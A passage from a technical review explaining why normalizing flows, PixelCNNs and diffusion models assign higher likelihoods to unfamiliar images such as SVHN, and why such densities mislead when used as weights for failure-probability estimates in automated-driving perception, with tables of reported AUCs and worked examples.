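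Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, showed how flows do this. Each coupling layer in a flow such as Glow splits the pixels into two groups, often in a checkerboard pattern. It leaves one group unchanged and uses it to compute a shift $t$ and a scale $s$ for the other:

$$y = (x+t)\,e^{s}.$$

The volume term is the sum of all the values of $s$, so training pushes $s$ up. But a large $s$ also makes $y$ large unless $-t$ is very close to $x$, and a large $y$ has a low density under the noise distribution. The likelihood is therefore high wherever the layer can predict the hidden pixels accurately from the visible ones. This is easiest in flat patches of colour, where each pixel matches its neighbours, and such patches look much the same in any collection of images. A flow trained only on images of clothing predicted the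 pixels of handwritten digits well.

Kirichenko and colleagues also hid half of the image at a time. The first layer then predicted badly, but later layers reconstructed the hidden half almost perfectly, even for digits. The first layer had stored information about one half of the image in the other half, and the later layers used it to reconstruct what was hidden. This method also works whatever the image shows.

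*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) measured how much of the likelihood comes from such local patterns by comparing an ordinary PixelCNN with one that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. The restricted model produces images with plausible texture but no recognisable objects.

| Trained on | Test images | Full model, bits per dimension | Local model, bits per dimension |
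|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |

Using the whole image rather than only local patterns reduces the bits the full model needs by 0.13 per dimension on CIFAR-10, or about 400 per image, but gives no reduction on SVHN. Those 400 bits are the model's evidence that an image as a whole looks like a CIFAR-10 photograph. Local patterns make SVHN images more likely than CIFAR-10 images by about 3,400 bits, which far outweighs that evidence.

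### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an identity. If $Q$ is the distribution of the test images and $p_\theta$ the fitted density, then

$$\mathbb E_{Q}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)-H(Q).$$

The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits the test images, and the entropy $H(Q)$, which training can't change, measures how unpredictable those images are. If the unfamiliar images have much lower entropy than the familiar ones, they can get higher likelihoods even though the model fits them worse.

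Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but the first table above gives a bound. The flow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN, and no model can average fewer bits than the entropy, so SVHN's entropy is at most about 2.057. The CIFAR-10 flow needs 2.389 bits per dimension for the same house numbers, so its misfit on them is at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. Unfamiliarity therefore does lower the likelihood that the CIFAR-10 flow gives house numbers, but their simplicity raises it by more.

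### Typical sets

In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, where it is about $10^{667}$ times the density at a typical sample. But nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre, close to $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4$, because there is far more volume at that distance than near the centre. This shell is an example of a typical set, the set of points whose log density is close to the average.

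Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that house numbers are to the CIFAR-10 flow what the centre is to the Gaussian. This would explain why the flow never generates anything resembling a house number. They proposed a test that rejects likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. For a batch of $M$ images, it compares the average log-likelihood with the training average and rejects the batch if

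$$\left|\,\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat H\,\right|>\epsilon,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images. Resampled batches of held-out familiar images determine the threshold $\epsilon$. With Glow, the test rejected the following shares of unfamiliar batches, and about 1–2% of familiar ones:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
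| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

A test that needs ten unfamiliar images at once is of limited use to a driver assistance system, which has to judge each frame as it arrives. The test also fails when the unfamiliar images have about the same likelihoods as the training images. For a flow trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10, the two likelihood histograms peaked at nearly the same value. For PixelCNN trained on images of clothing, the test rejected only 1% of batches of letter images at every batch size in the table.

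The comparison with the Gaussian shell does not hold literally. Another test in the same paper measured how far each image's noise vector lay from the shell of radius $\sqrt{D}$. It rejected only 35% of SVHN batches, even with 25 images per batch, and no MNIST batches. Choi and colleagues found that Glow mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and the celebrity faces to average radii between 42 and 54, so even the training data lay inside the shell.

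### Is the model simply wrong?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation, which assumes that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images has a high density at house numbers. They find it more plausible that even an infinite sample from that distribution would contain no house numbers. Their true density would then be zero, and any high density that a model assigns to them would be an error.

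They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If each digit in a long sequence is independently 1 with probability 75%, the most probable sequence is all ones. Yet that sequence lies outside the typical set, whose members contain about 75% ones. Replacing one member of the typical set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability, so small size and high probability cannot be reasons for excluding the all-ones sequence.

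A model can give impossible images a higher likelihood than possible ones and still score very well by the usual measures. In one example, the true distribution is uniform over a million possible images, and there are 10,000 impossible ones. A model moves 1% of the probability from the possible images to the impossible ones, spreading it evenly. Each possible image then has probability $0.99\times10^{-6}$ and each impossible one $10^{-6}$, so every impossible image is more likely than every possible one. The average log-likelihood of real data falls only from −13.82 to −13.83. With 100 impossible images, the model needs to move only 0.01% of the probability, and the log-likelihood falls by 0.0001.

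Experiments support the idea that training leaves this choice open. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow can give one collection of images high likelihoods and another low ones when trained explicitly to do so. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath did the same with an improved PixelCNN, without lowering its likelihoods for the familiar images. Some models therefore avoid the error and fit the training data equally well, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

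Zhang and colleagues also prove that any test on single images does no better than guessing against at least some kinds of unfamiliar image. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the best possible detector if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly over the whole space. Most such inputs would look like static, unlike images of house numbers.

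### The choice of prior

A flow or autoencoder usually maps images to a single Gaussian, called the prior. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, suspected that using a single Gaussian is part of the reason some unfamiliar images get a higher likelihood. If the images form separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers, a continuous map from one Gaussian also has to cover the gap between them, and unfamiliar images may fall in that gap.

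In one experiment, Glow was trained on FashionMNIST's trousers and sneakers with a separate latent Gaussian for each class, centred at +50 and −50 along one axis. The average log-likelihood of MNIST digits was −1,372 with a single Gaussian and −2,680 with two, the latter well below that of the clothing. A digit whose latent code was midway between the two centres would lose about $50^2/2 = 1{,}250$ in log-likelihood, close to the observed drop of 1,308.

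Separate clusters don't seem to be the main cause, because training on a single cluster doesn't cure the problem. When Kamoi and Kobayashi trained on only trousers or only sneakers with a single Gaussian prior, digits still got log-likelihoods of about −1,792 and −1,595, respectively. The two-Gaussian prior probably helps because the labels force the flow to learn a feature that separates trousers from sneakers, and digits don't fit either value of that feature. Changing the prior had only a limited effect on Glow when it was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, even after they cut the training data down to two clusters of similar images.

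### High density on very little volume

Kamkari and colleagues try to explain how a model can give images of house numbers a high density without generating any. A region with very high density can have almost no probability mass if its volume is small enough, and a set of images with few local dimensions can have an extremely small volume.

Their example is a model in three dimensions made of two Gaussians far apart. The familiar one has weight $1-\delta$ and is shaped like a thin sheet, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller $\varepsilon$ in the third. The unfamiliar one has the tiny weight $\delta$ and is shaped like a thread, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. The density at the centre of each is proportional to its weight divided by the product of its standard deviations, so

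$$\frac{p(\text{unfamiliar centre})}{p(\text{familiar centre})}=\frac{\delta/(\varepsilon^2\sigma)}{(1-\delta)/(\varepsilon\sigma^2)}\approx\frac{\delta\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}.$$

The unfamiliar centre has the higher density whenever $\varepsilon$ is smaller than about $\sigma\delta$. With $\delta=10^{-6}$, $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, the figures are:

| | Familiar sheet | Unfamiliar thread |
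|---|---|---|
| Probability mass | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |
| Local dimension | 2 | 1 |
| Relative volume | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-16}$ |
| Relative density at the centre | $10^{8}$ | $10^{10}$ |

The thread has 100 times the density but a millionth of the probability mass, so a million samples from this model would include about one from the thread.

More generally, each dimension that the unfamiliar images lack shrinks their volume by a factor of $\varepsilon/\sigma$. This explains why the pattern runs only one way. If the unfamiliar images had *more* dimensions than the familiar ones, a high density over them would also give them a large probability mass, and the model would generate such images.

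The number of dimensions alone probably doesn't explain the full 3,300-bit gap. Nalisnick and colleagues trained their models with added noise, normally about one grey level per pixel, so a model gains nothing by concentrating probability in a layer thinner than that. The longest line through the space of 32-by-32 colour images is about 14,000 grey levels, so having one fewer dimension can raise the log-likelihood by at most about 14 bits. To explain the whole gap, SVHN would need at least 240 fewer dimensions than CIFAR-10. Pope and colleagues' neighbour-based estimates are 19 dimensions for SVHN and 26 for CIFAR-10. Those estimates may be much too low, but part of the gap probably comes from directions in which both collections vary and SVHN varies less, as the contrast and smoothness explanations imply.

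### Local dimension as a detector

Kamkari and colleagues turned the explanation into a test that accepts an image as familiar only if its likelihood and estimated local dimension are both high. For a flow, they estimate local dimension by counting the singular values of the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to images) that exceed a cut-off. For a diffusion model, they adapt the score-based method of Stanczuk and colleagues. They choose the cut-off using only the training data.

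The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For likelihood alone, this is the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher likelihood than a random unfamiliar one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Flow: likelihood | Flow: both tests | Diffusion: likelihood | Diffusion: both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
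| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

These are large improvements, but the comparison somewhat favours the double test. Its AUC uses the best pair of thresholds at each false-alarm rate, and an engineer could find that pair only with examples of the unfamiliar images. The double test also can't score below likelihood alone, because setting the dimension threshold to zero reduces it to the likelihood test. Its results for faces are weak, given that a specialised energy-based model reached 0.887 on the same task. On the road, the test might reject images that are simple but common, such as an empty motorway under a grey sky.

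### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations describe different parts of the same effect. Local pixel patterns explain why a model gives high densities to smooth images it has never seen. The entropy identity explains why this raises the density of simple images more than that of complicated ones, and the variance formula is a rough special case of the identity that covers contrast. The geometric account shows how regions with such high densities can contain almost no probability. Kamkari and colleagues call their account complementary to that of Kirichenko and colleagues, which they use to explain why the thin, dense region coincides with real house numbers.

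The main disagreement is about whether a perfect model would show the effect. The typical-set explanation implies that it would, but Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue that it would not. Their argument assumes that the true distributions don't overlap, which they admit can't be tested. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that if the distributions do overlap, entropy could cause the effect even in a perfect model. But they concede that without overlap, a perfect model would give images of house numbers a likelihood of zero. Real models don't, so poor fit may be part of the cause.

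Kamkari and colleagues object to the explanation that the model fits poorly. They found that a flow trained on images of clothing gives its own generated images lower likelihoods than it gives images of digits. The flow fits its own samples perfectly, so poor fit can't explain this ranking. Density is therefore a poor guide to frequency even within the model's own distribution. This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, though, because their million-image example has the same property. Nearly all of that model's samples are possible images, yet the model gives each possible image a lower likelihood than any impossible one.

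The experiments rule out some simpler causes. The constant-volume flow shows that the effect doesn't need a varying volume term, and the ensemble shows that it isn't an accident of one training run. Training on a single kind of clothing shows that separate clusters aren't necessary. The local PixelCNN provides the most direct evidence for a cause, because it reproduces the SVHN likelihood without information about the whole image.

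### Do newer models still show it?

Newer generative models still give some unfamiliar images a higher likelihood, although the recent evidence covers a limited range of models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent kind of image generator, can fail catastrophically at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) examines continuous normalizing flows, which transform noise gradually instead of in separate layers. These flows map unfamiliar images to highly atypical noise, but in ways that the likelihood doesn't reflect. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) still describes the higher likelihood of some unfamiliar images as a limit on the reliability of likelihood scores.

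Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the entropy explanation by disturbing each image before passing it to the flow. The less an image resembled a stored set of familiar images, the more strongly it was disturbed. This raised the entropy of the unfamiliar images, and their likelihoods dropped below those of the familiar ones. The likelihoods stayed in this order even when the flow received only meaningless noise in place of the image. These results support the link between entropy and likelihood, but they also suggest that the detection comes from the comparison with stored images and that the flow contributes little.

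The effect seems to be specific to data like images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared a flow's likelihood with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. The flow had the highest average AUC, 0.858. They counted a failure only if most other detectors did clearly better, and found none. They attribute the difference to the lower dimension of tables and the weaker correlations between columns. Data on a few scenario parameters, such as speeds and gaps, are more like these tables than like images, so a density over them is less likely to have this problem.

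### Why density cannot serve as a weight

The cell-based reliability estimates described earlier use density as a weight, so high likelihoods for unfamiliar images directly distort the estimated failure probability. They would be harmless if the likelihood served only as a rough warning. Suppose a classifier errs on 0.1% of images from the familiar sheet in the two-Gaussian example and on half of those from the thread. Its true error rate is 0.10%, but an assessor who weights each region's error rate by the density at its centre would get 49.5%.

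The mistake can also make the estimated error rate too low. Suppose half of a fleet's frames show an empty motorway, where a detector errs on 0.1% of frames, and half show crowded junctions, where it errs on 5%. The true error rate is 2.55%. If the model's log-likelihood is 3,000 bits higher for the motorway frames because they are smoother, the junctions get practically no weight and the estimate is 0.1%. Fog pulls pixel values together much as greying does, so a model trained on clear-weather frames might give foggy frames higher likelihoods than clear ones, however rare fog is.

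Zhao and colleagues multiply the density by the volume of a cell, which solves the problem only if the density is nearly constant across the cell. In the two-Gaussian example, this approximation gives a probability of about 635,000 for a cube with sides of 0.1 around the centre of the thread, while the true probability is about $4\times10^{-8}$. In image space, the density can change by thousands of bits between an image and a slightly noisier copy, so the approximation would need cells far smaller than the MNIST cells, which already number $10^{472}$.

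An assessor can instead draw many samples from the generative model and count how many fall inside the region. This avoids confusing density with mass, but the count is only as accurate as the model's frequencies. As the example of the million images shows, a model can misplace 1% of its probability and lose only 0.01 in average log-likelihood. A good likelihood score therefore doesn't show that the model gives the right weight to a condition that occurs in 1% of frames.

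## Can corrected likelihoods or feature-space densities be used instead?

Some researchers have tried to correct the likelihood by subtracting the part that reflects an image's simplicity. Others have fitted densities to a neural network's internal features instead of to pixels. Nearly all of this work aims to flag unfamiliar inputs, and researchers usually judge it by the AUC.

### The corrections of 2018 and 2019

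In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) treated an image as background plus meaningful content and found that the background dominates the likelihood. For a PixelCNN model trained on pictures of clothing, an image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels.

To cancel the background, they trained a second model of the same design on damaged copies of the training images, in which each pixel typically had a 10–20% chance of changing to a random value. The damage destroys the objects but largely preserves overall statistics such as the amount of black. With $p_{\theta_0}$ for this background model, the score is

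$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x).$$

The AUC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for distinguishing clothing from handwritten digits, and from 0.095 to 0.93 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from SVHN's house numbers. Ren and colleagues tuned the amount of corruption on other sets of unfamiliar images, though they report that simulated ones can also be used.

The correction doesn't always help. *Resultant* (2024) shows that it widens the gap between the average scores of familiar images $P$ and unfamiliar images $Q$ by

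$$\mathbb E_{Q}[\log p_{\theta_0}(x)]-\mathbb E_{P}[\log p_{\theta_0}(x)],$$

which is positive only if the background model itself gives the unfamiliar images higher likelihoods. If the unfamiliar images are the more complicated ones, subtracting the background term will probably narrow the gap.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured simplicity with an ordinary image compressor. For models trained on CIFAR-10, log-likelihood and compressed file size had a correlation below −0.9. Their score subtracts the file size:

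$$S(x)=-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}-L(x),$$

where the first term is the model's bits per dimension and $L(x)$ is the compressed size in the same units. A high score marks an image as unfamiliar. A compressor that needs $b$ bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of about $2^{-b}$, so this score is also a ratio of two likelihoods. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets both corrections as likelihood-ratio tests with a stand-in for the unknown distribution of unfamiliar images.

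With the flow model Glow, the AUC for SVHN rose from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's, it rose only from 0.582 to 0.736. Serrà and colleagues compared each collection with the *training* images. New CIFAR-10 images compared in the same way had an AUC of 0.618, when it should have been 0.5. Part of the CIFAR-100 result therefore probably reflects the difference between training images and new ones.

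Choi and colleagues used an ensemble of five separately trained models. They expected the models to disagree more about unfamiliar images, so they subtracted the variance of the log-likelihoods from their mean:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb E_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

The score worked well in their experiments. This surprised them because, in a simple Gaussian example, it behaved just like the likelihood and was highest at the atypical centre. Ren and colleagues obtained only 0.221 with the same score for clothing against digits.

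### Two methods from 2026

Kim, whose method disturbs unfamiliar-looking images before the flow sees them, sets the strength of the disturbance by

$$x' = x+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\,((1-\lambda)\alpha)^2 I\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and $\lambda$ is the greatest cosine similarity between the image's features and those of any training image. The features come from a ResNet-152 classifier trained on ImageNet. The score is the likelihood of $x'$. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUC rose from 0.026 to 0.992, and it was at least 0.92 on all ten pairs of datasets. But using $\lambda$ alone as the score, without a flow, did as well or better on nine of the ten.

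To check whether the flow adds anything when the similarity is less informative, Kim then replaced $\lambda$ with random numbers that separated the two collections with an AUC of 0.76. The combined score reached 0.78–0.82. However, the familiar images in this check came from SVHN, where the flow's likelihood scores above 0.99 without any disturbance, so the noise had destroyed most of what the flow could contribute.

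Bomatter and colleagues drop the likelihood and test the noise vector $z$ that a continuous flow produces from an image. If the image is familiar and the flow is perfect, the $D$ elements of $z$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A small colour image gives 3,072 elements, enough for a statistical test on a single image.

One statistic, due to Anderson and Darling, compares the sorted elements $z_{(1)}\le\dots\le z_{(D)}$ with the normal cumulative distribution $\Phi$:

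$$S_{\mathrm{AD}}=-D-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(z_{(i)})+\ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big].$$

The other statistic measures repeating patterns in the noise, such as a checkerboard. It is the standard deviation of the noise's power spectrum divided by the spectrum's mean, and it is about 1 if the noise's elements are independent and higher if they contain such a pattern. The method ranks each statistic against its values for held-out familiar images and keeps the more extreme rank.

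They also re-tested two of the older corrections on the same flows, shrinking all images to 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the AUC.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Minus file size | Ensemble | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
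| SVHN | Faces | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.996 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| Faces | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.986 |

Subtracting the file size made the likelihood worse in four of the six cases. Kim obtained 0.800 for faces against SVHN by applying a complexity correction to another flow, so the result depends heavily on the implementation. The ensemble failed because its variance was about the same for familiar and unfamiliar images.

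The noise test is clearly the best of these, but it has weaknesses that matter for cameras. Its AUC averaged 0.85 over 19 kinds of artificial corruption of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.59 for the likelihood, but was only 0.64 for fog and 0.60 for changed contrast. It also flags familiar images with large plain backgrounds, because the flow doesn't turn flat areas into proper noise.

### Would a perfect density be enough?

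Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that these problems would remain even with a perfect model, because a density depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. As in a normalizing flow, an invertible change of coordinates divides the density at each point by the factor it stretches the space there.

Suppose a camera frame's average brightness $x$ lies between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, so dark frames are rare. One engineer records $x$, a second records $x^2$ and a third records $x^4$. All three have the same information, since anyone can recover $x$ from its square or fourth power.

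| Recorded value | Density at $x=0.2$ | Density at $x=0.8$ | Probability that $x$ is 0.1–0.3 | Probability that $x$ is 0.7–0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.4 | 1.6 | 8% | 32% |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 | 8% | 32% |
| $x^4$ | 12.5 | 0.78 | 8% | 32% |

The first engineer would call the dark frame unusual, the third would call the bright one unusual, and the second could not tell which was more unusual, even though all three know the true density exactly. Squaring is also a common operation, since it is roughly how software converts the values in an ordinary image file back into amounts of light.

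Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. Take any strictly positive density $p$ on a convex space and any continuous score $s$ that stays above some positive number. Replacing only the last coordinate by

$$z_D=\int_0^{x_D}\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

gives every point $x$ the density $s(x)$. In two or more dimensions, one can even exchange the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Forcing a model's latent codes to follow a standard Gaussian therefore doesn't determine which images end up in its dense regions. The typicality test has the same weakness, because it uses the same density.

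Le Lan and Dinh argue that pixel values already depend on camera tuning, tone adjustment and resizing, none of which anyone designed to make densities meaningful. Coordinates can therefore make densities misleading even if nobody chose them for that purpose. Pixel densities may still detect anomalies, but the theorem implies that their success depends on an assumption about how the coordinates relate to the anomalies, and that more data cannot replace this assumption.

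A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor. This is a good reason to prefer background models to plain likelihood, but the user then has to guess how anomalies are distributed. A change of coordinates also doesn't affect the probability of a region, as the last two columns show, or the pmi, which is an integral.

### Densities over a network's features

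Järve and colleagues suspected that the problem came mainly from working in pixel space. They fitted a diffusion model to the features that a ResNet-18 classifier computes just before its final layer, and converted the model's output into log-likelihoods.

Their theoretical case for density starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the best possible ranking uses the ratio

$$r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}.$$

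If unfamiliar data are spread uniformly, the numerator of $r$ is constant, so ranking by low density gives the same order as ranking by $r$, and no other score can have a higher AUC. But data spread evenly over $x$ are not spread evenly over $x^4$, so the assumption can hold in one set of coordinates and fail in another. Järve and colleagues conjecture that some transformation always makes the unfamiliar data uniform, but finding it seems to require already knowing how those data are distributed.

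They tested the method on OpenOOD, a public benchmark that sorts unfamiliar image collections into "near" ones, which resemble the training images, and "far" ones, which resemble them less. They compared the method with six leading detectors that use the same classifier, and with kernel density estimation on the same features.

| Classifier trained on | Unfamiliar images | Diffusion density | Best of six detectors | KDE |
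|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.596 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.917 | 0.935 | 0.608 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.762 | 0.811 | 0.553 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.794 | 0.829 | 0.553 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.522 | 0.837 | 0.507 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.638 | 0.939 | 0.508 |

The feature density had an AUC of 0.933 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair where pixel likelihoods fail, and this supports the suspicion about pixel space. The AUC was only 0.731 when the method was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. In that experiment, the held-out CIFAR-100 images also had a visibly different range of likelihoods from the training images, which Järve and colleagues attribute to overfitting. On ImageNet-200, the density was close to guessing for near images, and a single Gaussian did better (0.709 near and 0.772 far). Järve and colleagues suspect the diffusion model was too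 small for 200 classes or needed longer training.

A better density model may not help, however. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports an experiment with a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, fitted to features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The experimenters gradually replaced the covariance estimated from the data with one that treats all directions alike. Detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved, even though the model fit familiar images steadily worse. Among normalizing flows of various sizes trained on faces, detection of CIFAR-10 images improved as the likelihood rose, then declined as it rose further.

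The same paper gives a one-dimensional example that helps explain this. Familiar data follow a normal distribution centred at 0, unfamiliar data follow one centred at 2, and both have standard deviation 1. A model centred at 0 describes the familiar data exactly, but its AUC is only 0.855 because it assigns the same density to −2 and 2. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it useless as a description of the familiar data, but its density then falls from left to right across the data, and the AUC rises to 0.921, the best possible.

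### Ranking images and weighting them

In that example, the useless model would win a detection contest even though the exact one would give the correct probability for every interval, so detection benchmarks can mislead when the goal is a reliability claim. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also describes a hypothetical collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed would rate any dog as about 100 times more unusual than any cat. This is a problem for a detector meant to find other animals, but an operational weight is supposed to record how rare each kind of input is.

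The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Suppose 70% of a fleet's frames show clear days, 25% show nights and 5% show fog, and the network's error rates on them are 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The true overall error rate is then 0.82%. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 put the conditions in the right order, but weighting the error rates by these scores gives an estimate of 2.05%. Cubing the scores leaves their order and every AUC unchanged but changes the estimate to 0.58%.

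Ratios come closer to what an assessor needs. Ren and colleagues divide by the density of damaged training images. If the denominator were the test set's density instead, the ratio would be an importance weight, provided that its values were correct and not just their ranking. Correct weights average 1 over a large test set, which gives a simple partial check, but weights can pass it and still be badly wrong for a rare condition.

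Validating an operational weight would mean choosing a region in advance, computing its probability from the model, and counting how many inputs in a fresh random sample of operational inputs fall in it. If the model gives the region a probability of 1%, a sample of 10,000 independent frames should contain about 80 to 120 frames from that region. The results above measure how well a score separates one collection from another, and don't include this check. However, wherever the sample is large enough to check a weight, the count itself supplies the weight. The density model would be most useful for regions too rare to count, where this check isn't possible.

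The false-alarm rate in Bomatter and colleagues' method is the nearest thing to a calibrated probability. They use held-out familiar images to set the threshold so that the test flags at most a chosen share of them, for example 1%. If those images are a random sample of what the network receives in operation, the flagged region has a probability of at most about 1%. This holds even if the flow is a poor model, and would hold for a threshold on average brightness too, because the guarantee comes from counting how many held-out images are flagged.

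A region defined by a score can contain very different images. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that, for practically any single score, different distributions of images can produce the same distribution of scores. The proof takes images that share a score and moves probability from some of them to others. If frames with and without a pedestrian can receive the same score, one fleet could meet ten times as many pedestrians as another and still have the same histogram of scores. Jaziri and colleagues propose using several statistics from a diffusion model, which separates more kinds of image, but the proof still applies wherever different images have the same value for every statistic.

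Features discard information in a similar way. A classifier's answer depends only on its final features, so an assessor predicting that answer can ignore any variation the features omit, which greatly reduces the number of dimensions to model. But the omitted variation can change the *correct* answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a ResNet-18 trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and a standard distance measure on the features separated dogs from familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537. A density over those features could give the cat region the right probability without showing how many of the animals in it were dogs.

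Suppose one region of a pedestrian detector's feature space holds 2% of all frames, and the network reports no pedestrian in any of them. If 1% of those frames contain a person, the region adds 0.02 percentage points to the pmi. If 10% do, it adds 0.2 points. Unlabelled frames are enough to estimate the 2%, but estimating the share of those frames that contain a person requires labelled frames from that region, sampled as they occur in use.

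An assessor can use even an uncalibrated score to decide which frames to label. Suppose the score flags 1% of a random operational sample, and labelling shows errors on 20% of the flagged frames and 0.5% of the others. The pmi is then $0.01\times20\%+0.99\times0.5\%$, or about 0.7%. The assessor can label a larger share of the flagged frames, where errors are common, without biasing the estimate, because the 1% is counted from the random sample. A poor score only makes the labelling less efficient.

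## How is a test set's coverage of operating conditions measured?

Random samples from use give the most direct estimate of a failure probability, but developers assemble many test sets from public datasets, simulators or planned drives instead. To show that such a set is adequate, they usually compare it with a list of operating conditions. Measures of completeness show how fully the set covers the listed conditions and their combinations. Measures of representativeness show how closely the proportions of conditions in the set match those in use.

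The two test sets below each contain 1,000 frames for the same imaginary detector.

| Condition | Share in use | Error rate | Frames in set A | Frames in set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 64.9% | 0.1% | 250 | 650 |
| Clear night | 25% | 1% | 250 | 250 |
| Rain | 10% | 2% | 250 | 100 |
| Fog | 0.1% | 30% | 250 | 0 |
| All conditions | 100% | 0.545% | 8.3% errors | 0.515% errors |

Set A is complete, but its expected error rate is 15 times the true one. Set B is almost perfectly representative and its error rate is nearly right, but a tester who used it would not find out that the detector fails on 30% of foggy frames. Weighting the frames by each condition's share in use, as with the cats and dogs, can correct the error rate from set A but not the one from set B, which has no foggy frames to weight.

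*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses these words differently. There, "coverage" means how well a set of scenarios spans the ODD, and "completeness" means whether each scenario's description contains everything a test needs.

### Pairs and triples of conditions

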